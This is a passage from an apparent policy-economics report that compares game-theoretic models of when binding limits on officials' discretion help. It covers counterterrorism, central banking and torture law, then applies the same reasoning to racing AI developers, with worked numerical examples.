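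Di Lonardo's results also challenge the assumption that an attack always hurts the incumbent. In his model, attacks damage the reputation of left-wing incumbents but improve that of right-wing ones, and when the threat is high, voters re-elect right-wing incumbents however they perform. Elections would then give those leaders no additional reason to prevent attacks, so defenders of discretion could not rely on elections to make them use it well. The commitment problem would remain, because it comes from the executive's concern for security as well as for votes.

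## Theory: other models of when limits on officials help or harm

In Dragu and Polborn's model, the executive knows no more about the threat than the community or the voters do. The model therefore leaves out the most common argument for discretion, that officials see intelligence nobody else sees and a rule written in advance can't take account of it. Economists call the general problem delegation: a principal, such as a legislature, depends on an agent, such as a security agency, that knows more but wants something different. The principal can't pay the agent according to how well it decides, so it can only choose which actions to permit.

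### An agency that always wants more

Bengt Holmström set out the basic theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Suppose the seriousness of a threat, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agency observes it. The legislature wants a response equal to θ, but the agency wants θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants.

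*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a short proof of the classic result for this case. If the agency's bias, b, is below one half, the best rule is to cap the response at 1 − b. If b is one half or more, the bias outweighs the value of the agency's knowledge, and the legislature should fix the response at 0.5.

Let b be 0.2. With full discretion the agency overshoots by 0.2 every time, so the legislature's average loss is 0.04. Under a cap c, the agency chooses θ + b until that reaches the cap, and c from there on. The legislature's average loss is then:

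Loss = b²(c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³) ÷ 3

The first part of the loss comes from threats mild enough that the cap doesn't matter, and the rest comes from more serious threats. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b, or 0.8.

| Rule | Legislature's average loss |
|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.040 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.056 |
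| Fixed response of 0.5 | 0.083 |

When the agency's bias is 0.2, the best cap reduces the loss by about a quarter, but a cap below 0.6 is worse than no cap. The break-even cap is 1 − 2b for any bias b up to a third, so a legislature has less room for error when the agency's bias is small. If it believes the bias is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but the bias is really 0.05, the loss is 0.0046, compared with 0.0025 under full discretion. A cap that is too loose loses some of the possible benefit, but in this model it is never worse than no cap.

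Even the best cap sometimes forbids the right action. When the threat is above 0.8, the legislature itself would want a stronger response than the law allows. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) also notes that in the highest states, both sides would prefer to exceed the cap. The legislature accepts this because it can't distinguish these cases from the ones in which the agency is overreacting. A real emergency in which the law prevented the right response therefore doesn't show that the law was badly designed.

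A legislature could instead keep the decision and ask the agency for advice. But the agency has a reason to exaggerate, so the legislature can believe very little of what it hears. By Jain and Roy's formulas, an agency with a bias of 0.2 can credibly report at most whether the threat is in the lowest tenth of the range. The legislature's loss is then 0.061, more than under full discretion. This supports Richard Posner's view that people without special knowledge of security should not decide individual cases, but it does not support removing general limits, because a cap of 0.8 does better than either arrangement.

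The cap can also vary with public information. Jain and Roy consider a treasury that caps an agency's budget according to an independent council's economic forecast. Under such a rule, the treasury benefits most from learning that its aims and the agency's are far apart, because it then knows when to take discretion away. A security law might similarly tighten a cap shortly before an election, if that is when officials are most tempted to overreact.

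### When a simple cap is the wrong rule

These results depend on how the agency's wishes change with the threat. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the principal should permit one unbroken range of actions, which hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. By contrast, an agency that wants as much surveillance as possible, however serious the threat, will always do as much as a cap allows, so its choice reveals nothing about what it knows. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes this point about any agent whose preferences don't depend on the circumstances.

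A legislature may still use such an agency's knowledge if the agency makes more than one decision. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* considers an agent who wants more of two activities than the principal does. When this bias is too large for the principal to delegate either decision on its own, the principal does best to fix the total and let the agent divide it. For example, a law could fix the total amount of surveillance and let the agency divide it between two regions. The agency could then act on what it knows about where the danger is greater without being able to increase the total.

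The calculation also assumed that the legislature knows how likely each level of threat is, which is doubtful for new dangers. *Random Cap* (2026) drops this assumption and finds that a cap drawn at random gives the best guaranteed result if the bias is constant. For constant bias, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) instead finds that the best rule is a fixed default action plus a separate permitted range with random boundaries. It finds a random cap best when the bias is small for mild threats and grows with the threat. Legislatures are unlikely to set the limits in a criminal statute at random, but these results show that the best form of a limit is much less certain when nobody knows how likely each level of threat is.

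### Commitment against flexibility

A cap can be useful even if the official, unlike Holmström's biased agent, wants exactly what the public wants. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) shows this for a central bank that has private information and a commitment problem.

In their main example, people set wages according to the inflation they expect. The bank then privately learns θ, the inflation rate that would suit current conditions, and chooses actual inflation. Unemployment equals its natural rate, U, plus expected inflation minus actual inflation. Society's loss, which the bank shares, is half the square of unemployment plus half the square of the gap between actual inflation and θ. θ has mean zero and variance σ².

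Once people have set wages, the bank gains by creating a little more inflation than they expected. They foresee this, so average inflation rises to U, and unemployment is no lower than before. Solving the example gives these average losses:

| Policy | Inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | U + θ/2 | U² + σ²/4 |
| Fixed rate of zero | 0 | U²/2 + σ²/2 |
| Ideal promise, if people could trust it | θ/2 | U²/2 + σ²/4 |

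The loss under discretion is U²/2 higher than the ideal because the bank can't commit, and the loss under the fixed rate is σ²/4 higher than the ideal because the bank can't respond to events. The fixed rate is better than discretion only if U² is more than half of σ². If U and the standard deviation of θ are both 2, the loss is 5 under discretion and 4 under the fixed rate. If U stays at 2 and the standard deviation is 4, the loss is 8 under discretion and 10 under the fixed rate.

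Giving officials some discretion within a limit is usually better than giving them full discretion or none. Athey and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of economies, society should cap inflation and let the central bank choose any rate below the cap. The cap should be tighter when the commitment problem is worse, and if the problem is bad enough, the cap should leave the bank no discretion.

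This result doesn't depend on any assumption about how communities react to repression. It also includes a drawback of tight limits that Dragu and Polborn's basic model lacks. The more a security agency learns that others can't know, the more a tight limit reduces security.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) analyzes appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. People then expect less inflation, but this banker does too little to protect employment after a large supply shock.

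Rogoff shows that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation, compared with society. Society's own weight gives the best response to shocks, so increasing it slightly barely worsens that response but noticeably lowers expected inflation. As the weight keeps growing, the response worsens further and there is less inflation left to remove. By the same reasoning, the best security chief might be somewhat more reluctant than the public to use repression, but still willing to use it if the threat were serious enough.

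*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes changing the official's target instead. If the bank tends to produce inflation that is U too high, society can give it a target that is U too low. In the example above, the bank would then choose θ/2, the ideal policy, and remain free to respond to events. This is better than Rogoff's solution as long as unemployment doesn't persist from one period to the next. However, someone has to know U, and the bank has to treat the lower target as its own. A central bank's results can also be checked against inflation figures, while a security agency has no comparable published figure for how much repression the threat called for.

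### What voters see and reward

Defenders of discretion rely on elections to make officials use it well. Elections are less able to do this when voters see only some of what officials do. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government can pay for visible defenses against particular tactics or for general measures that voters can't see. It may care less about counterterrorism than voters do, or want to keep resources for its own purposes. Terrorists can switch to a tactic that the government hasn't defended against.

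Suppose terrorists can attack a plane, a train or a market, each with a 30% chance of success. Airport screening that cuts the chance for planes to 5% achieves nothing if they attack a train instead. Intelligence work that cuts the chance to 25% for all three targets makes people safer, but voters cannot know that the government did this work.

Bueno de Mesquita finds that a government under electoral pressure spends more on visible defenses than is best for society. The problem is worse if the government cares less about counterterrorism or more about enriching itself, and if terrorists have many tactics to choose from. In this model, the electoral argument fails even if no community withdraws its cooperation, because voters reward the wrong kind of effort.

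Bueno de Mesquita also finds that voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable, for instance by demanding less from the government in areas other than security. In Dragu and Polborn's model, making office more valuable can instead cause more attacks. The results differ because Bueno de Mesquita's government wants to do less for security than voters want, so a bigger reward brings its aims closer to theirs. The effect of changing officials' incentives therefore depends on whether they are shirking or overreaching.

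In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a cap on visible defenses would help if the government moved the money into intelligence work. But the government might keep the money instead, and voters couldn't tell the difference. An auditor with access to secret budgets might do more good than a cap.

Elections can also lead officials to do too little. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, study climate change and natural disasters, where a government must pay for prevention now and the benefits arrive over time. Voters in their model are fully rational but don't know what motivates their politicians. These voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would benefit voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

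Such behavior makes sense if extra spending looks like evidence of a bad motive, such as a wish to steer contracts to friends. Surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, so Gailmard and Patty's equilibrium may not describe all electorates. Where it does, a cap on prevention would be useless or harmful. A legal minimum might help, because legally required spending is weak evidence of an incumbent's motives.

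Voters' attention to motives and ability can also discourage a leader from using private information, which is the main reason for giving the leader discretion. In Fishman and Klunover's (2020) model, a competent incumbent knows the true probability of a disaster, and an incompetent one knows only the average. If the incumbent acts to prevent the disaster, voters may never learn whether the action was necessary. *To Act or not to Act?* finds that the competent incumbent uses the private information if voters judge the policy by its past outcome, but not if they judge the decision by what it reveals about future performance. In the second case, a limit on discretion sacrifices less, because the leader would not have used the information anyway.

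In a 2011 model by Justin Fox and Matthew Stephenson, judicial review can either discourage or encourage posturing, which means taking bold but ill-advised action to impress voters. If a court strikes down the action and voters treat the ruling as a sign that the action was unjustified, posturing becomes less attractive. But the court also protects the leader from the consequences of a bad policy, so a leader who expects the court to block a reckless measure can announce it just to look tough.

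Judicial review can therefore reduce or increase posturing. A clear prohibition fixed in advance might avoid some of this ambiguity, because voters would know the leader was proposing something illegal. It would not remove the problem if voters admired the leader for challenging the law.

### Agencies that want fewer limits

Security agencies often advise legislators on which legal protections to relax. Tiberiu Dragu argued in a 2011 article, *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, that an agency will want less privacy protection even when reducing it makes an attack more likely. He later applied a related model to free speech protections in *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention*.

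In the model, an agency and a terrorist organization each choose how much effort to make without seeing the other's choice. Weaker protections make attacks harder to prepare, so the terrorists prepare less. The agency then has less to find, so it also works less. An attack may become more or less likely, depending on which side's effort falls by more. The agency is better off either way, because it faces fewer plots and can work less.

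A simple example shows how these can differ. Let the probability of an attack be t(1 − a), where t is the terrorists' effort and a is the agency's. An attack raises the terrorists' payoff by 1 and lowers the agency's by 4. Effort lowers the agency's payoff by a²/2 and the terrorists' by kt²/2, where k rises as protections weaken. In equilibrium, a is 4t and t is 1/(k + 4).

| Terrorists' cost factor, k | Terrorists' effort | Agency's effort | Probability of an attack | Agency's payoff |
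|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.0% | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 5.6% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 6.3% | −0.38 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 5.6% | −0.28 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0% | −0.18 |

The agency prefers each row to the one above it. But weakening protections makes an attack more likely until k reaches 4, and the public is no safer than at the start until k is above 16. If protections had started out weak, with k above 4, weakening them further would have made people safer. The model therefore gives no general answer about how much protection the law should provide. But it gives legislators a reason to be suspicious when an agency says it needs more power, even if the agency knows more than anyone else and sincerely wants to prevent attacks.

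In a later paper, Dragu adds that legislators may weaken protections after an attack. An agency that expects this has a little less to lose from an attack, because its job will be easier afterwards. Suppose an attack would move the law from the first row of the table to the last for one later period, and the agency cares about that period as much as the present one. The agency would gain 0.30 in the later period, so its stake in preventing the attack would fall from 4 to 3.7. Dragu proves that the prospect of weaker protections increases the terrorists' effort, reduces the agency's effort, or both, and that it can make the original attack more likely.

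The effect would be weaker for an agency head who expects to be fired after an attack and so wouldn't get to use the new powers. Still, it is a problem for Dragu and Polborn's result on optimal caps, which requires someone to adjust the cap when voters demand more security. If a successful attack triggers the adjustment, officials gain from failing to prevent one. Legislators could reduce this problem by reviewing the cap on fixed dates or after new evidence about the threat.

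Mialon, Mialon and Stinchcombe (2010), in *Torture in Counterterrorism*, study how legalizing torture affects an agency's other counterterrorism work. Defenders of legal torture often imagine a ticking bomb, a captured suspect and no other way to stop the explosion. Mialon and colleagues point out that an agency faces this situation only if its other efforts have failed, and that the law can affect how hard it tries to prevent the situation from arising.

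In the model, the agency bears only part of the social harm from an attack and none of the harm from torturing innocent people. It chooses how much effort to put into methods other than torture, such as intelligence and screening. If these fail to stop an attack, it obtains either strong or weak evidence against a suspect. The law may ban torture, allow it only when the evidence is strong, or always allow it.

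Allowing torture when evidence is strong has two opposing effects on the agency's other work. The agency can rely on torture as a fallback, so failure matters less and it has less reason to work hard. Mialon and colleagues call this the decommitment effect. But harder work may also produce the strong evidence that makes torture legal, which they call the complementarity effect. Let q be the probability that other methods stop an attack, and h the probability of strong evidence against a guilty suspect if they don't. Let q′ and h′ be the increases in each from a little more effort. Legalization reduces other effort if and only if:

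h × q′ > h′ × (1 − q)

If torture is always legal, the agency gains nothing by collecting strong evidence, so only the decommitment effect remains and effort always falls.

Suppose an agency's effort e stops a planned attack with probability e and lowers the agency's payoff by e²/2, and the agency values stopping the attack at 0.8. Suppose also that torturing a guilty suspect works 40% of the time, and that strong evidence is available half the time regardless of effort. If torture is banned, the agency chooses an effort of 0.8, and 20% of planned attacks succeed. If torture is legal only when evidence is strong, it stops a fifth of the attacks that get past other methods, but effort falls to 0.64, so 28.8% of planned attacks succeed. If torture is always legal, effort falls to 0.48 and 31.2% succeed.

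The result reverses if the agency's other work was poor to begin with. If the agency values stopping the attack at only 0.3, 70% of attacks succeed under a ban, and 60.8% succeed when torture is legal in strong-evidence cases. Mialon and colleagues similarly find that legalization in strong-evidence cases reduces safety when other methods work well enough and the threat is great enough. If torture were nearly foolproof, allowing it in every case would make people safer, but more innocent people would be tortured. Mialon and colleagues doubt that torture is that reliable, and cite experiments in which trained police officers detected lies only slightly better than chance.

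Mialon and colleagues also give examples of agencies neglecting ordinary work. In 1995, Filipino police arrested Abdul Hakim Murad with bomb-making materials and an encrypted computer. They tortured him instead of trying to decrypt the computer, and he revealed little specific information. When the CIA decrypted it years later, it found detailed al Qaeda plans to blow up planes. Mialon and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the decommitment effect, so the cases show that it is plausible but not how common it is.

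Alan Dershowitz has argued that agencies torture even when it is illegal, so judges should control the practice by issuing warrants. Mialon and colleagues test this idea in a model where the agency can break the law and risk a penalty. Warrants can increase or decrease the agency's other efforts. If warrants increase those efforts, the evidence improves and the agency tortures fewer innocent people, as Dershowitz hopes.

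If warrants lead the agency to investigate less, it may start torturing suspects in cases where no judge would approve it. With less investigation, weak evidence against a suspect is a less reliable sign of innocence, so the agency is more willing to risk the penalty and torture the suspect anyway. Allowing torture with a warrant can therefore lead to torture without one, even if judges never relax their standards. This favors a complete ban over a narrow exception, but only if the penalty for breaking the ban is large enough to deter the agency.

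Procedural burdens can also affect how much an agency learns. Mialon and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Matthew Stephenson in which an agency decides whether to research a proposed action before taking it. Making the action more burdensome encourages research if the agency would otherwise have acted without it, but discourages research if the agency would otherwise have done nothing. Requiring a lengthy justification may therefore lead a reckless agency to learn more and a cautious one to learn less.

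The table compares the assumptions behind these results. For Bueno de Mesquita and for Gailmard and Patty, the effect of a limit is inferred from the mechanism they describe.

| Model | Officials' bias | Private information | What others can observe | Effect of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragu and Polborn (2014) | Shares the public's wish for security, but also wants re-election | None about the threat | The community can't see repression | A mild cap raises the net benefit; it reduces attacks only if cooperation matters enough |
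| Delegation, as in Jain and Roy | Always wants a stronger response | The agency knows the threat | The legislature sees the action, not the threat | A well-chosen cap helps; one that is too tight harms |
| Athey and colleagues | None, but a commitment problem | The bank knows which inflation rate suits conditions | The public sees inflation, not the reasons for it | A cap helps, and should be tighter if the commitment problem is worse |
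| Rogoff | Society appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does | Not essential | The public knows the banker's priorities | Some extra strictness helps; complete inflexibility goes too far |
| Bueno de Mesquita | Cares less about security than voters do, or wants resources for itself | The government knows its hidden spending | Voters see defenses against particular tactics only | A cap on visible defenses helps only if the money goes to hidden ones |
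| Gailmard and Patty | Varies between politicians | Politicians know their own motives | Voters see spending on prevention | A cap doesn't help; a minimum might |
| Fox and Stephenson (2011) | Wants to impress voters | The leader knows more about whether action is justified | Voters see the court's ruling | Judicial review can reduce or increase posturing |
| Dragu, on legal protections | Counts the cost of its own effort | None about the threat | Neither side sees the other's effort | Protections can raise or lower security; the agency always prefers weaker ones |
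| Mialon and colleagues | Bears only part of the harm from attacks and none of the harm to innocent people | The agency knows its effort and the evidence | Courts can punish illegal torture | A ban improves security if legalization would weaken other work enough |

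## Theory: what a binding rule does to competing AI developers

The officials in the models so far try to stop other people from causing harm. A frontier developer may cause the harm itself, so Dragu and Polborn's model needs changes before it can apply to AI companies. Its parts have these rough counterparts:

| Part of the model | Counterterrorism | Competition between AI developers |
|---|---|---|
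| Decision-maker | The executive | The leader of a frontier developer |
| Hidden action | Repression, such as covert surveillance | How fast the company develops models internally, and how much testing it skips |
| Cooperating party | A community that reports plots | Rival developers, who can also slow down |
| Audience | Voters, who see whether an attack happened | Investors and customers, who see products and revenue |
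| Reward | Re-election | A larger share of the market |
| Binding limit | A cap on repression | A cap on speed or risk, or a minimum amount of testing before deployment |

A cap on repression in counterterrorism gives up some protection, which extra help from the community may or may not make up for. An AI developer, by contrast, moves fast because speed is profitable, and this endangers other people, so a cap on speed reduces the danger directly, even if nobody cooperates more. Supporters of limits on counterterrorism therefore have to show that the community's response is large, whereas for AI, opponents of limits have to show that some response, such as a rival speeding up, is large enough to cancel the direct benefit.

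The audience also gives developers different incentives than it gives governments. Voters punish a government for an attack, but investors and customers reward a developer for better products, whatever risks it took to build them.

Much of the AI problem is therefore an externality rather than a commitment problem. The developer most like the executive wants restraint and would slow down if its rivals did, but it cannot convince them of this. They can't see how fast it is working internally, so they expect it to race, and they race too. Such a developer might welcome a law that limited its own conduct.

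The original model fits the government's discretion over AI better than it fits the developers' discretion. An agency with the power to block releases may rely on developers and their employees to report problems. If they expect the agency to use every report against them, they will report less, as a community does under heavy surveillance. A law restricting how the agency could use reports might then improve safety. Limits on developers work mainly through competition.

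### Two firms in a race

The following example is this report's own. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1. They compete for a prize worth 100, and a firm's expected share is one half plus half the difference between its speed and its rival's. The probability of a disaster is 0.4 times their average speed. A disaster costs each firm 150, whichever firm causes it. If a firm's speed is x and its rival's is y, then:

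Firm's payoff = 100 × (1/2 + (x − y)/2) − 150 × 0.4 × (x + y)/2 = 50 + 20x − 80y

| Rule | A's speed | B's speed | A's payoff | B's payoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 | 0.4 |
| Cap of 0.5 on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Cap of 0.5 on A only | 0.5 | 1 | −20 | 30 | 0.3 |

A firm that goes from a standstill to full speed gains 50 from the prize and loses 30 from the added risk, so it races whatever its rival does. It ignores its rival's loss of 80, of which 50 comes from the prize and 30 from the risk. Both firms therefore race, and each ends up with −10. Capping both firms' speed at 0.5 gives each of them 20 and halves the risk.

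A cap on A alone still reduces the risk, but it leaves A worse off than with no rule and B better off than under the common cap. Even a credible promise from A to limit itself would not help A, because B would race anyway. Each firm accepts a limit on itself in exchange for a limit on the other. In the counterterrorism model, by contrast, the executive can gain from a limit on itself alone.

The example may overstate the benefits of strict caps. The prize has a fixed size, so the firms gain nothing overall from faster progress, and a cap of zero would give each of them 50. If faster progress also brought better medicines or cheaper goods, the best cap for society would be higher. The example also assumes that a firm gains the same amount from speed regardless of its rival's speed. If a firm gained less from speed when its rival slowed down, one firm's decision to slow down could lead the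 other to do the same.

### The number of firms and their resources

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), restraint can spread among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

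According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development. Its competitors then slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. The firm is like an executive who benefits from a legal limit. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies calling for regulation while investing billions in development may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

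Adding firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. A firm that stays out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. The same thing happens in the two-firm example, where a firm that races gets −10 but would get −30 if it stopped while its rival raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from a model of investment under uncertainty, and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

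The critical number also matters for rules that limit resources, such as a cap on computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could then increase the risk, since firms would still decide how much of their remaining resources to spend on safety. A cap on speed would not have this drawback.

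Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, or the entry of a cautious public project, can help in some conditions. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Their model measures the effect on speed and safety, so it doesn't show whether a few large, government-backed companies would be acceptable for other reasons.

### When firms slow down without a law

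In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, below full speed. When the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a positive hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

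Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the safety threshold, which rises at rate g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth compared with pacing together. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival.

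These two amounts separate three kinds of outcome. The hazard in the table is Fudenberg and Koh's "effective hazard", a constant rate equivalent to the changing risk over a long race.

| Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two amounts | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not |

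In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range, between the dividing lines of 0.5 and 1. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345. But a leading firm that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, gets only 0.340. So each firm would like both to slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone.

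A binding rule would work differently in each range. In the middle range, it would mainly give each firm reason to expect the other to pace. Neither would then gain by racing, so light enforcement might be enough. In the lowest range, both firms would make more money by racing, so a rule would need penalties large enough to stop them. This range can still be very dangerous for everyone else. Firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so a risk too small to slow them down may be much larger than the public would accept.

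Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favor pacing. Patience helps for the same reason it can lead an executive to keep a promise without a law. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if any firm stops pacing, as long as the threat is credible and pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing.

The threat works only if firms can detect a breach. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing. Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is in the lowest range, and can survive any lag when it is in the highest. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

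In the example, the longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. With a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing survives a lag of at most 0.09 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.9, it survives a lag of up to 0.61 units. So the lower the hazard, the sooner firms need to see what their rivals are doing for pacing to survive.

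Firms could therefore gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. A disclosure rule might then partly replace a cap on speed. It would not help in the lowest range, where firms want to race even under full disclosure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when a firm may try to break out and win.

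Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model eventually see each other's capabilities without error. In Bagwell's model, even slight errors in observation could destroy the value of commitment. Outside estimates of a company's internal progress would be late and inexact, so pacing without a law may be harder than Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

### One lab's restraint and a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one company's restraint with a common rule in a numerical scenario. Three labs develop AI from the point where it can automate software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses what share to use for improving its models, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Finishing earlier improves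 a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

The scenario starts from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for improving models | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
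| One lab slows down | 0.06% at one lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

When one lab restrains itself, the effect is only about a quarter as large as when the same restriction applies to all three. The common rule in the last row would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69. It would also maximize the labs' joint payoff, not counting the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else.

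According to Gan, the gap arises because each lab counts only its own share of the harm it may cause and hopes to take the prize from the others. Extending a common rule by another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a racing lab would accept the same delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. The hope of winning the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points.

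In this scenario, a credible commitment by one lab leads its rivals to slow down, but this finding doesn't always hold. When one of three labs restrains itself slightly, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Requiring safety research reduces risk less than regulating how fast labs develop AI. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, the labs would use all the rest to improve their models. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

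The percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for such outcomes. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the common rule would cut it to about 4%. If the chance at full speed were below about 12%, labs racing at the assumed speed would not fit the model. The benefit of delay also depends on how labs use the time. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

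### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator could keep a promise both to hold risk low and to avoid falling behind a rival. The ceiling limits the combined hazard from three companies to 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% each. The deadline allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late, so development that would otherwise take 18 months can take at most 30. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is again 75%.

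Without any safety research, the last and most capable model in the scenario would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. In symbols, with a for productivity relative to that assumption:

Minimum time = ln(57) ÷ (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 ÷ a months

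This fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57. If safety research is less productive than that, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity (a) is at least 0.69. For the first year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research. Its total computing power meanwhile quadruples, so it can then repeat its original path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below 1, another version of the policy would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%, with the same 8% risk.

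A rule can fix how a lab divides its computing power instead of setting a ceiling on risk. If safety research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling lengthens the delay, while a fixed division of computing power keeps the dates the same but lets the risk grow. At half the assumed productivity, slowing development enough to stay under the ceiling would take 25 months instead of 12.

Slowing down can even make a catastrophe more likely. In the model, each advance to a stronger AI system adds some danger, and so does each month a system is in use. A slower lab makes the same advances but spends more months at each level. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits the share of computing power for improving AI systems to 7.7% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes labs do their research with older systems raises it by 16.8 points.

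The timing of safety research is another reason to be careful about early caps. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. If so, a cap on capabilities could give up some safety, as a cap on repression does. In Gan's scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is at or near the beginning of the scenario, unless stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also lose much of their value for later models. If both are true, the best time is about nine months in.

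The ceiling is harder to enforce than it looks from the arithmetic. An inspector can measure computing power, but somebody has to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe. Whoever makes that estimate has a good deal of discretion, even if the ceiling is written into law. The deadline is also a simplification, because the rival in Gan's model never reacts to what the lab does.

### Rules that lower safety

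A rule can backfire if it covers only some of the companies that contribute to a product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

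The table shows their example for the case where the companies split the revenue equally. In this example, revenue equals the final level of safety.

| Minimum safety level in the rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
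| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

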